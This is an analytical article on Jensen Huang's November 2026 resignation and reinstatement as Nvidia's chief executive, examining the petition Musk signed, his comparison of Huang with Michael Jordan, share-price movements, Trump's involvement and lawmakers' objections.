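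The organisers wrote that they had been shown no evidence that the woman in the affair worked for a foreign intelligence service. They argued that "suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership" and demanded "due process, not mob justice". They conceded that 33 years in charge put nobody "above accountability".

### Who wrote it

The organisers described the campaign as an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang endorsed it. They did not give their names, so outsiders can't check how independent they were or whether any of them worked at Nvidia.

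Brad Gerstner, chief executive of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, posted a separate letter on X the same day, which Gavin Baker of Atreides Management also signed. Their firms together held about $2.13 billion of Nvidia stock at the end of June, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a republished CNBC story. The two investors asked the board for a "slow, measured, and deliberate process" that left Huang's return open, but did not ask for his immediate reinstatement. They expected Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, to run Nvidia capably in the meantime. They also accepted that the decision was the board's to make and that it might decide against Huang once it had all the facts, in a passage that Ifeng's *英伟达两大股东公开信呼吁审慎决定领导层* (2026) translated into Chinese.

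Stand with Jensen called for Huang to be reinstated while the investigators worked, whereas Gerstner and Baker's letter asked for the facts before a decision.

### How Musk's signature became known

Musk announced that he had signed in a reply to another X user, posted at 3:51 pm New York time, judging by the post's ID number. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the reply. He didn't name the petition. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* said it was unclear which one he meant, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) noted that he had not clarified whether he meant a petition involving Nvidia employees.

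There were few appeals Musk could have signed, though. Gerstner did not post the investors' letter until about three hours after Musk's reply. Nvidia employees were also appealing for Huang's return through an internal suggestion box, but Musk doesn't work there. Stand with Jensen was public, asked for Huang's reinstatement and listed Musk as a signatory. The site didn't verify identities, so anyone could have entered his name, and his own post is much better evidence that he signed than the list is.

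Fathima Zahra H's article *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return* illustrated the news with a different post, in which Musk wrote only "Jensen" above a link. The post's ID number shows that he posted it at 12:51 am that Friday, fifteen hours before he mentioned any petition.

### The signatures

The campaign's counter showed about 43,000 signatures in Fathima Zahra H's report on Saturday 14 November. It had passed 115,000 by that afternoon in the United States, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026) reported that it passed 158,000 on Sunday, and Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026) gave a total of more than 179,000 on Monday 16 November. Musk's announcement may have sped this up, but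 heavy news coverage did too, and their effects can't be separated.

People signed on the website and stated their own job titles and connections to Nvidia, which the organisers admitted they had not verified. The total could therefore include invented names and duplicate signatures. The breakdown is even less reliable, because anyone could claim to work for Nvidia.

The number of people who signed as Nvidia employees rose from 2,980 in the first report to more than 7,500 on Sunday, which the organisers calculated was about 18 percent of the company's roughly 42,000 staff. By 20 November the claimed number had reached 10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026), which sensibly put "employees" in quotation marks. Nvidia could have checked the names against its payroll, but it had not commented on the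 letter when Evertiq reported on it. Even if every claim was true, more than four in five employees had not signed by Sunday. They did not necessarily oppose Huang, since many may have been busy or wary of taking sides in public.

The evidence of support from inside the company is better. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes a report by Wired, whose journalists had seen internal correspondence in which employees called for Huang's return. According to Fathima Zahra H, the suggestion-box thread drew more than 1,600 comments, most of them in his favour. Outsiders could not easily have written these, but 1,600 is not many for a company of that size, and one person can write several.

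More than half of the signatories called themselves shareholders, but the website would count someone with one share the same as Altimeter, which held 9.4 million. The letter was not binding. Shareholders can formally contact the directors by writing to Nvidia's secretary, Tim Teter, who compiles their letters, and a committee decides whether the matters they raise should go to the board, according to Nvidia's *Stockholder Communications with the Board of Directors*. The organisers relied on publicity instead, which at first did not seem to work. When the letter had 177,000 signatories, Reuters reported that the board was not considering Huang's return, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

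### Employees who did not want him back

Opponents inside Nvidia were harder to find. *Nvidia Employees Disgusted by Decision to Rehire* (Landymore, 2026) cites several from reports by Wired and Yahoo Finance. Before the reinstatement, one employee wrote on an internal platform that they might not be comfortable at a company where "such affairs are not taken extremely seriously". Another wrote that if Huang came back, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." The joke makes a serious complaint about fairness, because ordinary employees must take courses on proper conduct at work and can expect trouble if they ignore them.

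Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader at Nvidia, was unusual in expressing his doubts under his own name. He wrote on LinkedIn that he didn't "have a clear answer", since some people thought Huang's contributions had earned him another chance, while others feared the precedent of making exceptions for powerful leaders.

Crowds of employees applauded Huang when he returned to headquarters on 23 November. Freedman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ* that some staff called his return "the worst outcome". Landymore attributes the phrase to one anonymous engineer, who complained that Nvidia had already suffered from losing Huang and was now stuck "working for a jerk". The engineer was objecting to how Huang treats people, and might have done so without any affair. On 1 December, Kabas reported in *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within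 Nvidia, current employees say* that the affairs had damaged his standing among some staff.

Wired acknowledged that it's hard to tell how common these views are. Supporters could sign a public letter and hope Huang would hear of it, while opponents had good reason to stay anonymous in case he became their boss again. A count of signatures would understate the opposition even if every signature was genuine.

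### Whether Huang was owed due process

Due process is a legal term for the steps a state must follow before it takes away someone's freedom or property, including telling them the case against them and letting them answer it. Those rules don't bind Nvidia as an employer, and its board can generally replace a chief executive when it loses confidence in him, subject to his contract. The organisers were making a moral argument that a fair employer doesn't end a 33-year career over something nobody has proved.

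This is a good argument against removing Huang on suspicion of helping a spy. Nobody had published proof that Alice Huang was an asset, and the directors had written that they had no reason to believe anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets. If they pushed him out over that suspicion, they did it before their investigators had reported.

Nvidia may not have fired Huang. The company announced that he had resigned, although Morphet (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Bessent Urges Nvidia to Pick Outsider as Next CEO* that he had done so under pressure. The timing also suggests that his resignation was connected to the report about his relationship with a direct subordinate.

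Directors can investigate a reported relationship with a subordinate much faster than they can investigate espionage. It may take months to find out whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and the best evidence may be secret. But the directors could ask Jensen Huang whether he had had a relationship with a subordinate. In public he had so far admitted only to infidelity, so the people who signed the letter that weekend could not be sure the report was true, though the directors may have been. His later admission of "affairs" to the Senate makes it more plausible that the directors had enough to act on without settling anything about China.

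A conflict of interest would have been another reason. A conflict exists when a private tie could pull against someone's duty to their employer, even if they never act on it. If Alice Huang was the woman in the affair, as news organisations reported, then Nvidia's chief executive was involved with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The board could object to that even if she had never met a Chinese intelligence officer.

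The demand to reinstate Huang during the investigation is the weakest part of the letter. Employers often suspend people on full pay while investigating them, without deciding that they did anything wrong, so Huang could have had a fair hearing while suspended. A chief executive's power over witnesses is a particular reason to suspend him. An employee might hesitate to tell a lawyer about a relationship with the boss if he could read what they said and still set their pay.

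But instead of suspending Huang, the board began looking for a permanent successor, which is a much bigger step. The organisers' complaint about this was fair, but Gerstner and Baker's proposal addressed it better. Keeping Kress in charge and delaying the choice of a successor would have protected the investigation while leaving open the possibility of Huang's return.

Hsu (2026), in *For workplace culture champions, Jensen Huang's return is 'unfathomable'*, reported for NPR that people who had worked to promote diversity and inclusion in Silicon Valley took Huang's return as a message that only money matters. Due process doesn't answer this objection, which is about consequences, because an employer can hear an executive out, establish every fact and still be too lenient.

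### Bessent's call for an outsider

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the return that Musk's letter called for. On Sunday 15 November he told Fox News that Nvidia needed "a dramatic shake-up" and that the board needed "to go outside the company" for its next chief executive, which would have ruled out Kress as well as Huang.

He was concerned about export controls rather than adultery. He asked whether Nvidia had been pressing "seemingly illicit sales" to China to inflate its revenues and earnings, and wanted answers from the board and its outside lawyers within ten days. If Nvidia's culture had encouraged such sales, hiring an outsider would make sense, because anyone promoted from within might have helped create that culture or have past decisions to defend.

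But this was a question, and no investigation had established that Nvidia knowingly broke the rules. Bessent was already recommending a remedy before he had the answers, which left him open to much the same criticism as the letter's organisers. He also had no formal say in the choice. The board reinstated Huang before Bessent's ten days were up, with encouragement from Bessent's own president.

### How signing went beyond Musk's earlier remarks

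Until that Friday, Musk had not asked anyone to act. On 8 November he had agreed with a post that called Huang irreplaceable, and on 11 November he had answered a hypothetical question about hiring him. By signing the letter, he asked Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back, a day after they had announced the opposite. His signature also makes it harder to believe that he was seriously trying to recruit Huang, since someone who hoped to hire him would be unlikely to ask Nvidia to take him back.

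Musk also had more information when he signed. By Friday afternoon, news organisations had reported relationships between Huang and two employees, and Musk probably saw at least one of the reports.

Musk may have signed the letter without accepting the organisers' argument. His post mentioned reinstatement but not an investigation or a fair hearing. The next morning he gave a commercial reason, which Evertiq quoted. He said that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen" and that at least some critical ones would be lost without him. If that was true, it was a reason to want Huang back whether or not the board had treated him fairly.

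## Musk's comparison of Huang with Michael Jordan

Musk compared Jensen Huang with the basketball player Michael Jordan twice in the week after Huang resigned. On Friday 13 November he reposted a scene from "Air", a film about Jordan, with the caption "Jensen". On Wednesday 18 November he said in an interview at the New York Times DealBook Summit that Nvidia parting with Huang was like the Chicago Bulls dropping Jordan. The interview was his fullest statement on the scandal. He made a good case that Nvidia depended heavily on Huang, but that alone doesn't show that the board should have kept him.

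### The scene from "Air"

The 2023 film "Air" tells how Nike signed Jordan in 1984, before he had played a professional game. In the two-minute clip, a Nike executive played by Matt Damon tells Jordan that great people face criticism and hardship but that their achievements last. The best-known line is "You're gonna be remembered forever because some things are eternal." Many people took it as Musk's verdict on Huang's 33 years at Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Salutes Jensen Huang With Air Movie Clip* (2026).

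The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had posted the clip first, so Musk did not pick the scene himself. Musk posted it less than a day after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. The post reads like a farewell because the speech is about how people will remember Jordan. That afternoon, Musk announced that he was signing a petition to bring Huang back.

The scene is an odd fit for the scandal in one respect, because Huang was in trouble partly over conduct he had admitted. The Jordan in the film has done nothing wrong, and the speech warns him about the downsides of fame.

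### What Musk said at the DealBook Summit

Musk appeared by video at the DealBook Summit, an annual conference in New York, where the financial columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Like kicking Michael Jordan off your team’* (2026). The interview lasted nearly an hour and began with Huang. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *马斯克哽咽声援！* (2026) that Musk choked up while talking about Huang.

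Webindia123's *No one can replace Jensen* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes Musk at the greatest length. He said he didn't say one thing in public and another in private, and called Huang "an old friend of mine". He then said Huang meant as much to a team as Jordan, "perhaps at his peak level". He asked the audience to imagine running the Bulls in the middle of the second season, just before a winning streak, "and then you kick Michael Jordan off your team". He said this "doesn't seem like a smart decision to me".

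*Elon Musk Calls Jensen Huang "Michael Jordan at His Peak"* (Duprey, 2026) quotes a shorter version in which Musk says outright that "it was a mistake". The longer wording is probably closer to what he said, because it has the loose grammar of speech.

When Sorkin asked whether he would hire Huang, Musk answered, "Well, of course." He had written a week earlier that hiring Huang would be an honor. Musk called him "one of the most talented entrepreneur CEOs in history" and thought he was still somewhat stunned. He also likened the resignation to a script by George R.R. Martin, the "Game of Thrones" novelist, who is famous for killing off major characters without warning.

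Musk wanted the decision reversed. According to 金融界, he said that either the board would change its mind or shareholders would have to replace the directors at a shareholders' meeting, which he admitted was rare. He added that everyone he knew thought Huang should stay on as chief executive. 东方财富网's *马斯克后悔中期选举花钱“打水漂” 称Anthropic希望扩大算力合作* (2026) also reported this remark. However, Musk's acquaintances are not a representative sample, and those who disagreed may not have told him.

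Musk was fair to disclose the friendship before he made his argument. Listeners also needed to know that his companies buy Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia owns shares in SpaceX, but he mentioned neither in the remarks that Webindia123 quotes.

### How well the comparison fits

Musk's account of Jordan's career is questionable. Jordan missed most of his actual second season with a broken foot, and the Bulls lost far more games than they won. He peaked years later. Musk presumably meant that the Bulls would have been foolish to drop Jordan before the championships.

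The Bulls did lose Jordan near his peak, though, when he retired in October 1993 after three championships in a row. The next season they won 55 of their 82 regular-season games, only two fewer than the year before, but did not win the title. He returned in 1995, and they won three more championships from 1996 to 1998. This partly supports Musk, because the team remained very good without Jordan but was no longer the best. If the same were true of Nvidia, losing Huang would not ruin the company but could shrink its lead over rival chipmakers.

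A chief executive's contribution is harder to measure than a basketball player's. Jordan scored the points himself, whereas Huang's work reaches customers through about 42,000 employees, many of whom would keep doing the same jobs under another chief executive.

The bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out why Huang left. A team should keep its best player if the only question is how well he plays, but nobody on Nvidia's board had said that Huang was bad at his job. In a closer parallel, Jordan would have broken the team's rules, and officials would have suspected a foreign rival of trying to get the playbook through someone close to him. The Bulls might still have kept him, but the decision would no longer have been obvious.

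### Musk's reasons for calling Huang irreplaceable

"There's no one that can really replace Jensen," Musk said. His most concrete point was about suppliers. He said Huang had built relationships with them over decades and ate street food with them in South Korea and Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. A supplier that can't fill every order has to decide who comes first, and it may well favour someone its managers have known and trusted for years.

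Musk had already made this point on 14 November, when he called many of Nvidia's supply deals a handshake with Huang. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says some of Nvidia’s 'critical' deals could be lost* (2026) correctly reported him as saying that several supply agreements depended on personal relationships. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk says Nvidia's critical deals hinge on Jensen Huang personally* (2026) instead took him to mean Nvidia's relationships with its customers. The difference matters because Nvidia had more trouble making enough chips than finding buyers.

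Musk did not name a supplier or a deal that was in danger. Nvidia was forecasting revenue of $130 billion for a single quarter, according to Duprey, and few suppliers would turn away a customer of that size because its chief executive had changed. Nvidia would more likely have lost some favours, such as priority when capacity was short. Huang could have introduced his successor to his contacts, and he had a strong financial reason to do so because he still owned 3.6 percent of the company.

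Musk also said that Huang "understands technology incredibly well". Huang does, having trained as an electrical engineer and designed chips before he co-founded Nvidia, but plenty of other executives in the industry understand chips, so this does little to show that he is irreplaceable. Colette Kress comes from finance, but she was only the interim chief executive, and the board was looking for a permanent successor.

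Musk said that Huang's team loves him and that many of them had turned down better-paid jobs out of personal loyalty. Musk may know of such cases first-hand, because his companies recruit the same kinds of engineers. Open Magazine noted, however, that Musk did not name any of these employees or suggest that any had decided to leave. It also asked how much of the apparent loyalty to Nvidia was loyalty to Huang. Money also explains some of it. Nvidia pays its staff partly in shares, which they receive over several years, so anyone who left while the price was rising gave up a lot.

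Finally, Musk said that Huang "does the roles of several people". If so, the board would have struggled to find one person to replace him, but it could have divided his work among several. For example, one executive could have managed suppliers while another led product design. The new team would have needed time to learn to work together, and decisions might have been slower, but the company could have planned for this.

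Many people understand chips and some have good contacts at TSMC, but very few combine these with the devotion of Nvidia's engineers. So Musk was probably right that no single successor could have matched Huang in the first year or two.

### Why key-person risk also counts against Huang

Investors call this kind of dependence key-person risk, the danger of relying on one person who would be hard to replace. The risk depends on how likely the company is to lose that person and how much damage the loss would do. Musk argued that the damage would be great and concluded that Nvidia should keep Huang, which is sensible for the next few months.

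But keeping Huang doesn't remove the risk. He was 63 in November 2026 and would eventually retire or die. If important supply deals really were handshake agreements, Nvidia needed to put them in writing and have other executives get to know the suppliers. A board that keeps an irreplaceable chief executive without doing this only postpones the problem, which may get worse as he takes on more. Musk's praise is therefore also a criticism of how Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years.

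The suspicions about Alice Huang make the dependence more worrying. A foreign intelligence service that wants to learn about or influence a company gains most by approaching the one person who knows its technology, suppliers and plans. If Musk was right about Huang's importance, Huang was an especially attractive target. A company in this position needs stricter security around its chief executive than one that spreads knowledge and authority among several people. None of this shows that anyone obtained anything from Huang.

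金融界 reported that Musk conceded Huang had certainly made some mistakes, but said he did not believe Huang was disloyal to the United States. Musk may be right about his friend's character, but the suspicion was that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang, and a loyal person can give away information or be influenced without knowing it.

In the remarks quoted from the interview, Musk did not discuss the reported relationships with employees. Huang's importance also counts against him here, because an employee who believes the company can't survive without him has little reason to expect a complaint to succeed, and colleagues who adore him may make complaining even harder. Nvidia later took some account of this. On 24 November, the day after his return, Huang told staff that the company had begun letting his direct subordinates report his behaviour to the board, according to Yildirim (2026),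 in *Jensen Huang Is No Longer the Trillion Dollar Man*. He also reportedly admitted that he had violated Nvidia's code of conduct.

### What Harvey Jones and Hakeem Jeffries said

Before Musk gave the interview, Harvey Jones, the new chairman of Nvidia's board, told investors on the company's third-quarter earnings call that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He said Huang had resigned after it came out that his personal behaviour had been "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" and its cultural norms. Duprey presented these comments alongside Musk's as the board's side of the disagreement, but Jones was not replying to Musk.

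Jones gave the explanation that had been missing from the resignation announcement on 12 November. He cited Huang's conduct and did not say that Huang had endangered national security. Musk's argument has little bearing on this reason. A code of conduct that makes exceptions for the most valuable employee is of little use to the people who work for him, and Jones could have agreed with all of Musk's praise and still wanted Huang to leave.

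Jones also announced a new committee to strengthen oversight of national security policies and compliance with export controls. That would have been useful under any chief executive. His firm line on Huang held only until 23 November, when the board reversed itself.

Webindia123 reported that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had called any move to bring Huang back unacceptable, but the quotation it gives is less clear. Jeffries said "No," then called it unacceptable for the most advanced American technology to be "potentially" diverted to the Chinese Communist Party in ways that might put Americans at risk. Hardly anyone in American politics would defend such diversion. The "No" may have answered a question about Huang's return, but Webindia123 does not give the question.

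If Jeffries did oppose the return, he still had to explain how Huang's presence made diversion more likely. No investigation had established that Huang knew of any diversion. Jeffries had no vote on Nvidia's board, though members of Congress write the laws on chip exports and can summon executives to testify.

### What the share price can show

Nvidia's share price looks like an independent test of Musk's claim. It fell while Huang was leaving and soared when he came back. Investors had money at stake, so they had better reason than most commentators to think carefully about his value.

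Nvidia's shares fell by more than 8 percent on 12 November, when the company announced Huang's resignation. A week later, according to Duprey, they were trading near $152.95, down 29.55 percent in a month. Nvidia's market value had dropped from a reported record of $5.7 trillion to about $3.7 trillion. But that month began around 19 October, before the New York Times published its allegations about Alice Huang and well before Huang admitted anything, so his departure can't have caused all of the fall.

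Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher on 23 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) reported that they closed up 31.05 percent at $164.50. CBS News' *Trump, tech leaders and investors cheer Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026) put the company's gain in value at $1 trillion. The shares fell 5.86 percent the next day, a loss of more than $230 billion in value, according to Yildirim.

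| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19, during trading | about $152.95 | down 29.55% in a month |
| Friday 20, at the close | about $125.50 (calculated from Monday's rise) | down about 18% from Thursday's quoted price |
| Monday 23, at the close | $164.50 | up 31.05% in a day |
| Tuesday 24, at the close | about $155 | down 5.86% in a day |

Percentage changes have to be multiplied because the second one applies to the new price. A rise of 31.05 percent followed by a fall of 5.86 percent gives 1.3105 × 0.9414, or about 1.23, which is a net gain of about 23 percent over the two days. Using the rounder figure of 30 percent for Monday gives a net gain of about 22 percent.

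The 23 percent figure depends heavily on the starting point, so it is not a reliable measure of Huang's value to Nvidia. The shares lost about 18 percent between Thursday's quoted price and Friday's close, a week after Huang had resigned, and it isn't clear why. Tuesday's close was less than 2 percent above Thursday's price and still below the price before Huang left, so his return did not undo the whole fall.

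Shares in the data-centre companies IREN and CoreWeave, the chip company Astera Labs and the computer maker Dell also rose more than 20 percent on the day of the reinstatement. *Nvidia surges 30% after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq index rose 7 percent during trading. To measure the effect of one piece of news, economists often subtract the movement of similar shares. Nvidia's own gain was roughly 8 to 10 percentage points if the four companies are the right comparison, or about 25 points if the right comparison is the Nasdaq 100, which closed up 6.06 percent.

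Neither subtraction is reliable. The four companies were among the day's biggest gainers, so they make the rise in other shares look larger than it was. Some of them also depend on Nvidia's chips and may have risen because Huang was back, in which case subtracting their gains removes part of the effect being measured. Nvidia makes up a large part of the Nasdaq 100, which causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

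The rise in the share price when Huang's return was announced understates his value to the share if investors already thought he might come back. Suppose a share is worth A with Huang and B without him, and investors put the chance of his return at p. They should pay about pA + (1 − p)B before the announcement and A after it, so the price rises by (1 − p)(A − B) rather than by his full value, A − B. The price rose by about $39 on 23 November. If investors had given Huang a one-in-five chance of returning, his full value would be 39 ÷ 0.8, or about $49 a share.

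But Huang's return was not the only news. The board also said that, after hearing from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed "no national security risk". That suggested the government was not about to punish Nvidia over the scandal, which would have pleased investors whoever was in charge. The end of a messy search for a successor was also good news. Some of the earlier fall may have been a reaction to how suddenly Huang left, and an orderly handover might have cost shareholders much less.

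Tuesday's fall is no better a measure of Huang. Yildirim attributed part of it to remaining problems, including questions from Congress and tighter controls on chip exports.

The share price does support the more modest claim that many investors preferred Nvidia with Huang to Nvidia without him, even after the newspaper reports. Musk was not alone in thinking Huang extremely valuable. But investors can be wrong, and they were judging the company's future profits, not whether employees could work safely for its chief executive.

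Nvidia's sales could eventually have provided better evidence. Duprey wrote that the company had kept up its pace "under Kress" in the third quarter, with revenue up 103.2 percent to $115.84 billion, but that quarter had ended in October, when Huang was still in charge, and Kress only presented the results. Duprey more reasonably suggested that the fourth quarter would test whether Nvidia could thrive without its founder, but that test never took place because Huang returned after eleven days.

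## Musk's reply when Nvidia reinstated Huang

On Monday 23 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang was its chief executive again, and Musk replied on X, "The mistake has been corrected". His earlier statements suggest he meant that parting with Huang had been bad for Nvidia. No investigation had publicly cleared Huang by then. Musk didn't claim that one had, although President Trump, who had pressed the directors to take Huang back, did make that claim.

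### The two posts

Musk posted the reply at 9:41 am New York time, going by its ID number. *Musk, Altman, Ackman and Burry react to Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as an answer to Nvidia's announcement. The announcement was at least forty minutes old by then, because Brad Gerstner, one of the two investors who had written to the board, had posted a screenshot of it at 9:01.

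Musk had already written "It is done", according to BriefTea's *Elon Musk Says 'The Mistake Has Been Corrected'*, a very short item based on a report by the Indian channel CNBC TV18. BriefTea places this post shortly after the announcement but doesn't mention whom Musk was answering, if anyone. This matters little, since Musk was acknowledging Huang's return without judging it.

Musk did judge Nvidia in his reply. He didn't say who had made the mistake, but he almost certainly meant the directors. Five days earlier, at the DealBook Summit, he had said that either they would change their minds or shareholders would have to replace them.

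### How the board came to change its mind

On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Huang had offered to come back, according to ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026). But Semafor reported at the time that some directors were still pushing for his return (Stanciuc, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*, 2026). Those who opposed his return also lost a leading candidate for the job when Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract.

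Nvidia's shares fell steeply that week. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would bring Huang back. The board met late that night and voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia said the directors had met with Huang several times and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Jones called him the right person for the job and said his return was in the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. On national security, the board relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" but named neither the officials nor their evidence, as Mollman pointed out in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether intelligence officials had assessed the risk or the president had simply vouched for Huang.

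Nvidia also did not mention the code of conduct, which Jones had cited six days earlier to explain the resignation. The directors did not withdraw that explanation or call the resignation a mistake.

### Trump's part in the decision

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly". "I convinced them," he said. "I made the deal." Semafor reported that he had dialled into the board meeting to argue for Huang. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in the interview he said only that he was "represented" there. The White House confirmed that he was "totally involved".

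Tangermann (2026), in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*, took Trump to be implying that his administration had strong-armed the directors. The remark Tangermann quotes doesn't show that. Trump said the directors had asked for assurance about national security and the government had given it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot". Directors who already wanted Huang back might have asked for that assurance to protect themselves if something came out later. But a call from the president is hard to treat as ordinary advice when his administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

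Trump also had money at stake. Gioino reported that Nvidia was one of his three largest individual shareholdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million. The White House says outside advisers run his investments without his direction. When CNBC asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

### What Trump claimed about Huang's conduct

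Trump had been more cautious at first. On 16 November he told reporters that he didn't know Alice Huang was a spy. Asked about reinstating Jensen Huang, he said, "I would not mind that. I think he learned a big lesson." By 20 November he was calling for Huang to return to Nvidia after "a big apology". Trump added that Huang had come up in his talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and that Xi had called Huang brilliant.

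After the vote, Trump wrote that the government had no reason to think Huang's return posed a risk to national security. He also relayed confirmation from the attorney general, Todd Blanche, that the government "does not possess evidence that he [Huang] has engaged in any unlawful conduct", as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk reacts to Jensen Huang’s return as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

This statement describes only what the government had found so far, and it covers only crimes and other breaches of the law. An executive can, for example, violate his company's rules without breaking the law.

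Trump went much further in the CNBC interview, saying that a "very thorough investigation" had "exonerated" Huang and determined that he "did nothing wrong". ABC News asked the White House which investigation he meant. If Reuters' sources are right, the Justice Department never formally investigated Huang before his return, so it can't have been that department's. The claim that Huang did nothing wrong is also hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks the week before about a big apology from Huang.

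### Whether Musk influenced the board

Musk campaigned for Huang's return. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, wrote that Musk and many others in technology "had lobbied" for it. Euronews' *How Trump and Silicon Valley got Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) mentions both Musk's support for the campaign and Trump's pressure. Mathis (2026), in *How did Jensen Huang return to Nvidia so quickly?*, thought that cheerleading by technology executives in general had "played a role".

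It is much harder to show that Musk changed a director's mind. The lobbying on record consists of public posts, a signature and an interview. Jones ruled out Huang's return four days after Musk signed the open letter, so the signature had no visible effect at first. By the following Sunday, the share price had plunged, Haas was no longer in contention and the president had intervened. Any of these could have mattered more than Musk.

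Musk may still have helped. Some directors already wanted Huang back, and public support from one of Nvidia's best-known customers would have made their case easier to argue. Huang thanked "leaders across the industry" for their support when he returned, though he would probably have done so anyway. A private call from Musk to a director or to Trump would be better evidence, but the main accounts of the vote don't mention one.

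### What Musk could have meant by "mistake"

Most of Musk's arguments, from the supply deals to the comparison with Michael Jordan, were about the business. Reading "mistake" as a bad business decision fits those arguments. It also fits "corrected", because Nvidia reinstated Huang after eleven days.

Musk could instead have meant that the directors acted before they knew the facts, as the organisers of the open letter he signed had argued. But the directors still didn't have the facts on 23 November. The organisers could reply that reinstating Huang only restored the job he had held before anyone judged him. That would be a good reply if the board had brought him back provisionally, but Jones declared "every confidence" in him. If the directors' mistake was to decide too early, they arguably repeated it when they reinstated him.

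Jones also attributed the resignation to Huang's personal behaviour, not to the unproven suspicions about Alice Huang, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation.

Trump claimed that Huang did nothing wrong, which would make removing him a mistake in the strongest sense. Musk conceded at the DealBook Summit that Huang had made some mistakes, which suggests that he doesn't go as far as Trump. His view seems to be roughly that Huang behaved badly but Nvidia should have kept him anyway.

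### What was unresolved when the board voted

Several matters that bore on Huang's fitness for the job were still open:

- Nobody had publicly settled whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence or whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.
- The board's own investigation of the reported attempt by foreign intelligence to target Huang was unfinished. Nvidia promised that it would "proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate.
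- The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites.

The directors had declared that Huang posed no national security risk before their security experts could advise them. The board's new committee on national security and export controls was still engaging the lawyers who were to hire those experts. The vote was unanimous, so the independent directors overseeing the investigation of Huang had also voted for him. They may be capable of following the evidence, but they would now have to admit an error if it went against him.

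### The objections from lawmakers

Democrats objected mainly to the timing. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called the reinstatement outrageous and demanded that Congress question Huang, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang*. Representative Debbie Dingell said serious national security concerns remained unaddressed, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker accused Nvidia and the administration of overlooking accountability. Republicans also asked whether Nvidia's chips had reached Chinese entities and whether the board had assessed the security risks properly.

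CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* reported that some lawmakers had called the move "reckless". The word suits the objection about timing, since the directors took a risk by reinstating Huang before the investigation ended, even if investigators eventually find nothing against him.

Outlook India (2026) listed Senator Elizabeth Warren among those who reacted to Huang's return. At the Senate hearing ten days later, she made a wider complaint about how he had run Nvidia before the scandal. That complaint would stand even if the board had waited for its investigators before voting.

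Newsweek asked Nvidia for comment on the day of the return, but Mollman's article does not include a reply. The company had partly answered the critics in its announcement by promising to finish the investigation, cooperate with the government and hire a chief compliance officer. These measures are sensible, but they don't explain why Huang had to return before the investigation was over.

### Huang's testimony

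Before his reinstatement, Huang had agreed to give a transcribed interview to three House committees on 1 December, with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to follow the next day, according to Stanciuc's *‘The American people need answers’* (2026). He kept the appointment. The closed-door interview lasted 12 hours, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

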